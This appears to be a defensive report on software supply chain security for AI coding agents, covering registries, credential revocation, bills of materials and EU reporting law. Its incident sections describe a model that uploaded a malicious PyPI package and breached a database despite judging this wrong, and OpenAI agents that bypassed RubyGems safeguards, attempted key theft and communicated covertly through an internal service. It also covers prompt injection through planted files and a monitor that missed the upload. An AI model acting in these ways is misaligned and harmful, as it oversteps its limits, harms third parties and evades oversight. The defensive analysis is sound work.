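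Khan saw suspicious failures in Cline's nightly release workflow between 31 January and 3 February, but could not tell whether the intruder had got in through the issue-sorting agent. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an investigation of the attack, concludes that the intruder did get in that way. It reports that someone using the account name glthub-actions found Khan's test before he announced it and exploited the same weakness. If so, a reply to Khan's first report could have prevented the release.

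Cline told Khan that requiring a maintainer's approval for production releases had reduced the exposure. The intruder bypassed that check by using the token to upload directly to npm. Plate advises users to watch for releases that lack attestations when the package normally has them.

### Instructions in project files

Text that misleads an agent can also be in a project file that the agent reads. For example, the Miasma worm of June 2026 left an instruction for Cursor's agent to run a credential stealer as part of setup. Expert Insights' *Supply Chain Attackers Are Targeting AI Coding Tools* (2026) summarises a review of ten months of supply chain attacks by the threat intelligence company Intel 471. Intel 471 expects new registry controls to make older methods less reliable, and found that attackers were already probing the configuration files of tools such as Cursor and Claude Desktop.

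These files affect agents on developers' own machines, where most of the remedies for the issue-sorting agent are missing. Such an agent usually runs under the developer's login, so it can read her keys and use any session she has left open. Giving it a separate GitHub identity does not help if her personal token is in a file it can open. The team would have to run the agent in a container or under a separate user account, with access to only the project folder and a token for that project.

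### The package that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded

An agent can also get a credential that nobody gave it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a security test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional company's network. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but the machine was online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the test. The prompt also set no limits on where the model could search.

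A model found instructions in a fictional company's documents that said to install a Python package that did not exist on PyPI. The model obtained an email address, opened a PyPI account and published a malicious package under that name. PyPI's permissions worked as designed, because any new account may claim an unused name. The same rule makes package names that models invent dangerous, because an attacker can register them.

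PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed and run it. One was a security company's malware scanner, which exposed credentials to the package. The model used them to get into the company's database. Running the scanner on a machine without credentials would have prevented that second intrusion. A dependency cooldown would not have helped, because a scanner has to examine new releases.

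Anthropic at first considered the incident closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the model had described its surroundings as simulated. But early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution."

In September, Anthropic (2026) revised this diagnosis. Its researchers restarted the model from various points in the transcript and added clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the upload to recklessness in pursuing the task and to biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

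In a simulated version of the test, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models acted harmfully only after writing that the environment was simulated, which was true this time. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the original incidents.

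Better-trained models may reduce the risk, but the test had no technical control that would have stopped an upload. A sentence in a prompt does not restrict network access. Blocking all outbound traffic from the test machine would have prevented the model from reaching PyPI, whatever it concluded about its environment.

### OpenAI agents on RubyGems

In May 2026 a flood of packages forced RubyGems, the public registry for the Ruby programming language, to stop accepting new users for four days. *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) attributes the packages to AI agents running inside OpenAI. Kitts and colleagues count more than 2,000 submissions on 11 and 12 May, five more packages later that month and 83 on 18 June.

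The agents could publish without a stolen credential because RubyGems lets anyone open an account. They also got around its email confirmation, which let them create accounts in large numbers. When they published a package, a separate documentation service automatically processed it, running the agents' code on its own machines. The agents used this to fetch pages from British council websites, including publicly available meeting calendars and agendas.

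They also tried to steal other users' RubyGems keys through a flaw that was unknown at the time. These keys could have let them change packages people already trusted. Kitts and colleagues don't know whether the attempt succeeded. RubyGems fixed the flaw more than two months later.

Most of the evidence that the agents belonged to OpenAI is circumstantial. Hundreds of the packages have "oai" in their names, and 15 list it as their author, but anyone could have typed those letters. In a blog post, Willison (2026) finds the files that the packages fetched more persuasive. These files resemble those sought by agents that had earlier edited disused wikis, and OpenAI has confirmed that those agents were its own.

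OpenAI has since confirmed that its agents were also involved at RubyGems, but describes their tasks as benign (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*). The tasks may well have been harmless, since the council pages were public, but that does not make the methods harmless. The investigators could not establish why the agents chose those methods because they had no access to the agents' reasoning.

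RubyGems told Constantin that it can't tell who wrote the packages. The account and email address visible to a registry don't identify an agent or the company running it. That company's logs are therefore the best record of what its agents did. According to the investigators, OpenAI had not told RubyGems that it was responsible. Willison concludes that OpenAI either could not find the attack in its logs or found it and chose not to report it.

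OpenAI's agents also misused a package service inside the company. Willison recounts that in May an agent with an impossible task discovered that it could write files to the service. A few days later, another agent, whose task lacked a key file, left a note there asking whether anyone had it, and other agents began to read and write messages. An agent that only installs packages needs only to read from such a service, so a read-only token would have prevented the notes. It might not have stopped agents from exploiting a flaw in the service itself on 26 May to reach the internet indirectly.

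Limiting the tokens a company issues can't protect credentials that other organisations leave exposed. During the Hugging Face intrusion in July, agents used third parties' publicly accessible credentials, according to OpenAI.

### Tiered access and the limits of approval

At a September 2025 meeting reported by Rahman and colleagues, practitioners suggested tying an agent's access to the experience of the developer using it. Experienced developers could have agents change code or coordinate workflows, while junior engineers could use them only to read. The participants also discussed giving every agent a clear identity, defining who owns an agent-driven workflow, and preventing information from leaking between agents. Some of their organisations already block or tightly limit agents' use of the Model Context Protocol to connect to internal systems.

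The argument for tiers is that people can only supervise actions they understand. Participants said many of their junior engineers rely on AI-assisted coding and often lack a basic understanding of networks and build systems. Such an engineer may not notice that an agent has loosened a workflow's permissions.

However, tiers do little against prompt injection, because a hidden instruction also works on a senior developer's agent, which has more access. Tiers reduce the number of agents with broad access but don't make those agents any safer. In a team of five, everyone may qualify for the top tier anyway. Setting access by task would be safer, because even the most senior developer's agent would have only read access when sorting issues filed by strangers.

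Both approaches still leave some actions for a person to approve, and people who receive many requests may stop reading them. If an agent asks for approval 100 times a day and one request in a thousand is harmful, the developer will see a harmful request about once every ten working days. The meeting produced no figures on how often people approve requests without looking, but participants described being overwhelmed by alerts about dependencies.

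The team can reduce the number of approval requests by making most dangerous actions impossible and requiring approval only for the few that matter, such as merging, publishing or contacting a new address. Each request should show the actual change or destination. The agent's summary is less reliable, because injected text can influence it as well as the action.

A program can also screen an agent's actions before a person sees them. When Anthropic tested its safeguards on the three incidents it had analysed in depth, the automatic checks that Claude Code uses to block dangerous actions would have stopped two. Its newer live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. But another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the PyPI upload because that reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

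## Tracing exposure and withdrawing access after a breach

Removing a malicious package does not protect the secrets it has already copied. If the five-person team learns that its build machine installed a malicious package the day before, the attackers may already have every secret the machine could read. *From Compromised Package to Cloud Breach* (Trent, 2026) cites a report by the security researchers Rubrik Zero Labs, who found that stealing credentials was the main aim in just over half of the incidents they studied. In one campaign, the malware took credentials even if the developer cancelled the installation after its script had run.

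Parts of the malware may also remain after the package is removed. Akamai, a security company, found that the Mini Shai-Hulud worm added commands to Claude Code and VS Code that stay in place after the npm package is uninstalled. Other malware has replaced common programs with fakes or added the attackers' own login keys to the machine.

On the first day, the team has to find the machines that installed the compromised package, list and revoke the secrets those machines could read, rebuild the machines, and check what anyone published in the meantime.

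### Which machines installed the package

The team needs to know which versions were affected and the exposure window, the period when people could download them. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) lists the malicious Trivy image tags as 0.69.4, 0.69.5, 0.69.6 and "latest", and gives the window as 18:24 UTC on 19 March to 01:36 UTC on 23 March. But Docker also reports that it worked with Aqua to remove the images at about 08:00 on 23 March, so a cautious team would search for downloads up to that time.

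Because the "latest" tag moved during the attack, the team has to compare the hashes of the images it downloaded.

The team's lockfile history shows which versions its builds should have used, and build logs show what each machine installed and when. A private mirror's log is more complete because it also covers laptops and packages that nobody added to a lockfile. If the build platform destroys each runner after its job, the logs must be stored elsewhere. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* recommends keeping backups, especially of logs, in storage that prevents changes. Without it, an intruder could delete the entries that show which machines the attack reached.

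The team should repeat the search whenever the publisher corrects its notice. Cursor, for example, corrected its notice to add a second malicious version of the Claude Code extension.

### Revoking five secrets

Revoking a credential makes the service reject it, while rotating it also means issuing a replacement. If a team rotates its credentials one at a time, an intruder can use an old credential that still works to read the replacements, as may have happened at Aqua Security in March.

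Suppose the build machine had a GitHub token and a key to the cloud service where the team stores its secrets. The team replaces the GitHub token on Monday and the cloud key on Tuesday. On Monday night, the thief uses the old cloud key to read the new GitHub token. Revoking the cloud key on Tuesday doesn't affect that token, so the thief still has access.

Replacing the cloud key first doesn't help if the old GitHub token can still start a pipeline run that reads the new key. The team therefore has to revoke both old credentials before it issues either replacement. In general, a team should not issue a new secret while an intruder might still have a working credential that can read it.

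The table applies this rule to a build machine with five secrets. The team should revoke all five before replacing any of them.

| Order | Secret | What a thief could do with it | Reason for its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GitHub token that can change code and workflows | Run a pipeline that reads the other secrets | It could expose every replacement |
| 2 | Cloud key that can read the secret store | Read the stored secrets, including new ones | It could also expose replacements, so the team should revoke it within minutes of the first |
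| 3 | PyPI token for the team's library | Publish a malicious release | It could harm outsiders and help an attack spread |
| 4 | Container registry password | Replace the image that the team's servers run | The harm begins only when a server downloads the new image |
| 5 | Hugging Face token that can read the private weights | Copy the weights | It gives no access to the other secrets |

The order of the last three depends on the circumstances. If Hugging Face's records show that someone is downloading the weights, the team should first revoke the token being used, because it can't undo a completed copy.

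Revoking everything first stops builds and releases until the team issues new credentials. This is less disruptive if the production servers have their own credentials that the build machine could never read, because those can stay in use.

The team should revoke an exposed secret without waiting for evidence that someone has used it. After the Shai-Hulud worm exposed some PyPI tokens, PyPI revoked them even though it had no evidence of misuse.

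### When revoking a token triggers a trap

Sometimes revoking a stolen token immediately does more damage than waiting. Infinum's *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine*, a first-hand account of responding to the Mini Shai-Hulud worm, describes a background program that checked every 60 seconds whether a stolen token still worked and deleted the developer's home folder if it didn't. According to Akamai, someone published the worm's code on 12 May 2026, so other attackers can now copy the trap.

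Trent advises revoking credentials before any deep investigation. This conflicts with Infinum's experience only if the infected machine is still running. The team can switch the machine off and then revoke its credentials from a clean one. Switching it off erases any evidence in its memory, but the trap can't run and the files remain available for investigation. On a temporary runner with nothing worth saving, the team can revoke the credentials immediately.

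The clean machine matters for the replacements too, because malware on the infected one could copy each new secret as the team created it.

### Rebuilding and checking what the thief did

The team should reinstall each affected machine from an image made before the attack and delete any build caches the machine could write to. It should also inspect project settings files before restoring them from a backup, because restoring them may bring back the commands the worm added to Claude Code and VS Code.

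Next, the team has to check what anyone did with the old credentials. An account or login key that the thief created is a separate credential, so it keeps working after the team revokes the stolen token. The same may be true of temporary cloud sessions that the thief opened with the stolen key. The team should check:

- **GitHub** for unexpected commits, workflow changes, new keys and new members
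- **PyPI** for releases that nobody on the team made, and for new maintainers
- **the container registry** for images whose hashes don't match a known build
- **the cloud service's audit log** for new roles, reads of stored secrets and bulk listing or copying of files
- **Hugging Face** for changed models, if the stolen token could write to them

If the theft happened before late July 2026, the team should also look for files added to old PyPI releases. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) reports that only 56 of the 15,000 most popular projects had added a build for Python 3.14 to a release more than 14 days old. Such late additions are rare enough that the team should be able to check each one by hand.

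Provenance can help identify releases that did not come from the team's pipeline.

### What a bill of materials records

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of a program's components. When a registry announces a malicious version, a company with up-to-date SBOMs can search them for it instead of inspecting each product. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) adds models and datasets. The table shows the main fields and how the team could use them.

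| Field | Example for a package | Example for a model | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and version | LiteLLM 1.82.7 | The model's name and commit hash | Do we use the affected version? |
| Supplier | The project on PyPI | The account on Hugging Face | What else came from the same source? |
| Hash | SHA-256 of the package file | SHA-256 of each weights file | Do we have the malicious file or a genuine one? |
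| Relationships | The package that required it | The base model it was fine-tuned from | How did it get in, and what else depends on it? |
| Training data | Not applicable | Names and versions of the datasets | Which models did a poisoned dataset affect? |
| Author and date of the list | The build pipeline, at build time | The training pipeline, after training | Could the list be out of date? |

Two formats are in common use. CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, can attach a model card to a model, with its task, architecture, training datasets, test results and known limitations. Version 3 of SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, has separate sets of fields for AI models and datasets, which can record how a model was trained, how the data was collected and any known biases. Both formats make many of these fields optional, so a valid file may leave out the one a team needs in an incident.

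An SBOM for the team's container image wouldn't have listed Trivy, because the scanner ran in the pipeline and was never part of the image. But Trivy could read the pipeline's secrets, so the team also needs an inventory of its build tools and the actions its workflows use.

The SBOM also omits packages that the coding agent installs by itself. The pipeline usually generates the SBOM when it builds the image, but the agent may install a library in a temporary folder days later and delete it within an hour. A scan after that would not find the library. If the agent can install packages only through the private mirror, the mirror's log will still show which package it downloaded and when. If each agent session has its own identity, the log would also show which task led to the installation.

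Even a complete bill of materials doesn't record which secrets a component could read, so the team has to keep the inventory of secrets separately. It should also store both lists where the build machine can't change them.

### How a registry quarantines a package

PyPI can limit the damage for everyone by quarantining a project, which hides it from the index that installers read and stops its owner from changing it (PyPI, *Project Quarantine*, 2024). Previously, administrators' main option was to delete the project, which they could rarely reverse. Quarantine also goes further than yanking, an older feature that lets maintainers withdraw a release but still allows people to install it.

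From August to December 2024, PyPI quarantined about 140 projects, cleared one and removed the rest. The cleared project had contained deliberately obscured code, which PyPI's rules forbid, and its owner corrected the problem.

In PyPI's 2024 design, quarantine covers a whole project instead of a single release. This suits packages created to spread malware, which usually have only one release. But if an established package has one malicious version, quarantine also blocks the clean versions, so unrelated builds may fail. PyPI accepted this because such cases were rare at the time.

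PyPI also proposed rules for automatic quarantine, based on reports from trusted researchers, known as observers. Two reports from observers would trigger a quarantine, as would one from an observer and one from anyone else. Ordinary users' reports would count as one report in total, however many there were, so nobody could take a rival's project offline with fake accounts. Under these rules, the 13 user reports that PyPI received about LiteLLM in March 2026 would not have triggered a quarantine without a report from an observer.

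Automatic quarantine isn't always faster. Telnyx's quarantine took longer after the first report than LiteLLM's, perhaps because the system had to wait for enough trusted reports. Its main advantage is that it works at night or at a weekend, when no administrator is available. According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, PyPI has only one full-time safety engineer, supported by volunteers and outside reporters. They handled more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025 and closed 66 per cent of them within four hours and 92 per cent within a day, which left about 160 that took longer.

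A quarantine on PyPI doesn't delete copies on private mirrors or developers' machines. PyPI (2025) now publishes each project's status in its index so that installers and mirrors can act on it. A mirror that doesn't act on the status may keep serving a malicious file it copied earlier.

### What the allied governments advise

The AI supply chain guidance that New Zealand's NCSC shares with seven other countries' agencies comes from the Australian Signals Directorate (2025), which first published it in October 2025 and last updated it on 5 March 2026. The other agencies are from Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. All eight advise organisations to:

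- maintain both an SBOM and an AIBOM, or equivalent records, and require them from suppliers
- prepare an incident response plan for the AI supply chain
- ensure that suppliers report vulnerabilities and incidents when they discover them
- put security requirements and each side's responsibilities in contracts
- keep a register of the model versions they have verified, tested and approved

The guidance is voluntary and lets each organisation set its own priorities. It has no deadlines for reporting incidents and no advice on the order in which to revoke credentials. According to TechInformed, it refers readers to CycloneDX's machine learning format for AI bills of materials.

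### Reporting duties under the EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has imposed binding reporting duties on manufacturers since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer here is anyone who sells hardware or software in the EU under their own name, even if someone else built it. The duties also cover products that were already on the market, including ones the manufacturer no longer supports. Most of the Act's other requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

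The duties apply to the team if it sells its coding agent as a program that customers in the EU install. If customers only use the agent through a website, it is probably exempt. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that software that runs remotely is outside the Act unless it supports the functions of a covered product.

Official summaries are less clear about when reporting begins for open-source stewards, which are organisations, such as foundations, that support open-source software for commercial use. The *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lists stewards' duties without a separate start date. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* states that all entities must now report. But Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, gives 11 December 2027 as the start date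 for stewards.

Manufacturers must report vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are exploiting, as well as severe security incidents. The deadlines are as follows:

| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware | The same |
| Fuller notification | 72 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware | The same |
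| Final report | 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | One month after the 72-hour notification |

An incident counts as severe if, among other things, it has put or could put malicious code in a product or on its users' systems. The Act's wording, "capable of leading to", suggests that the theft of a publishing token could be reportable before anyone has used it. The team should therefore consider its legal duties while it is still revoking credentials.

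The reporting period starts when an initial assessment gives the manufacturer reasonable certainty about what happened, according to Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the European Commission's guidance. The early warning can be brief, but for an incident it must state whether the manufacturer suspects a malicious act and, where applicable, the EU countries where it knows the product is available.

The manufacturer files one report through ENISA's online platform, addressed to the national incident response team of the country where it makes most of its security decisions. Markovic notes that a report sent to the wrong country's team may be invalid, and the manufacturer would then have to resubmit it. The manufacturer must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves. If it doesn't do so in time, the national team may inform them instead.

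Breaking the reporting rules can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Under the Act, reporting an incident does not in itself increase a company's liability.
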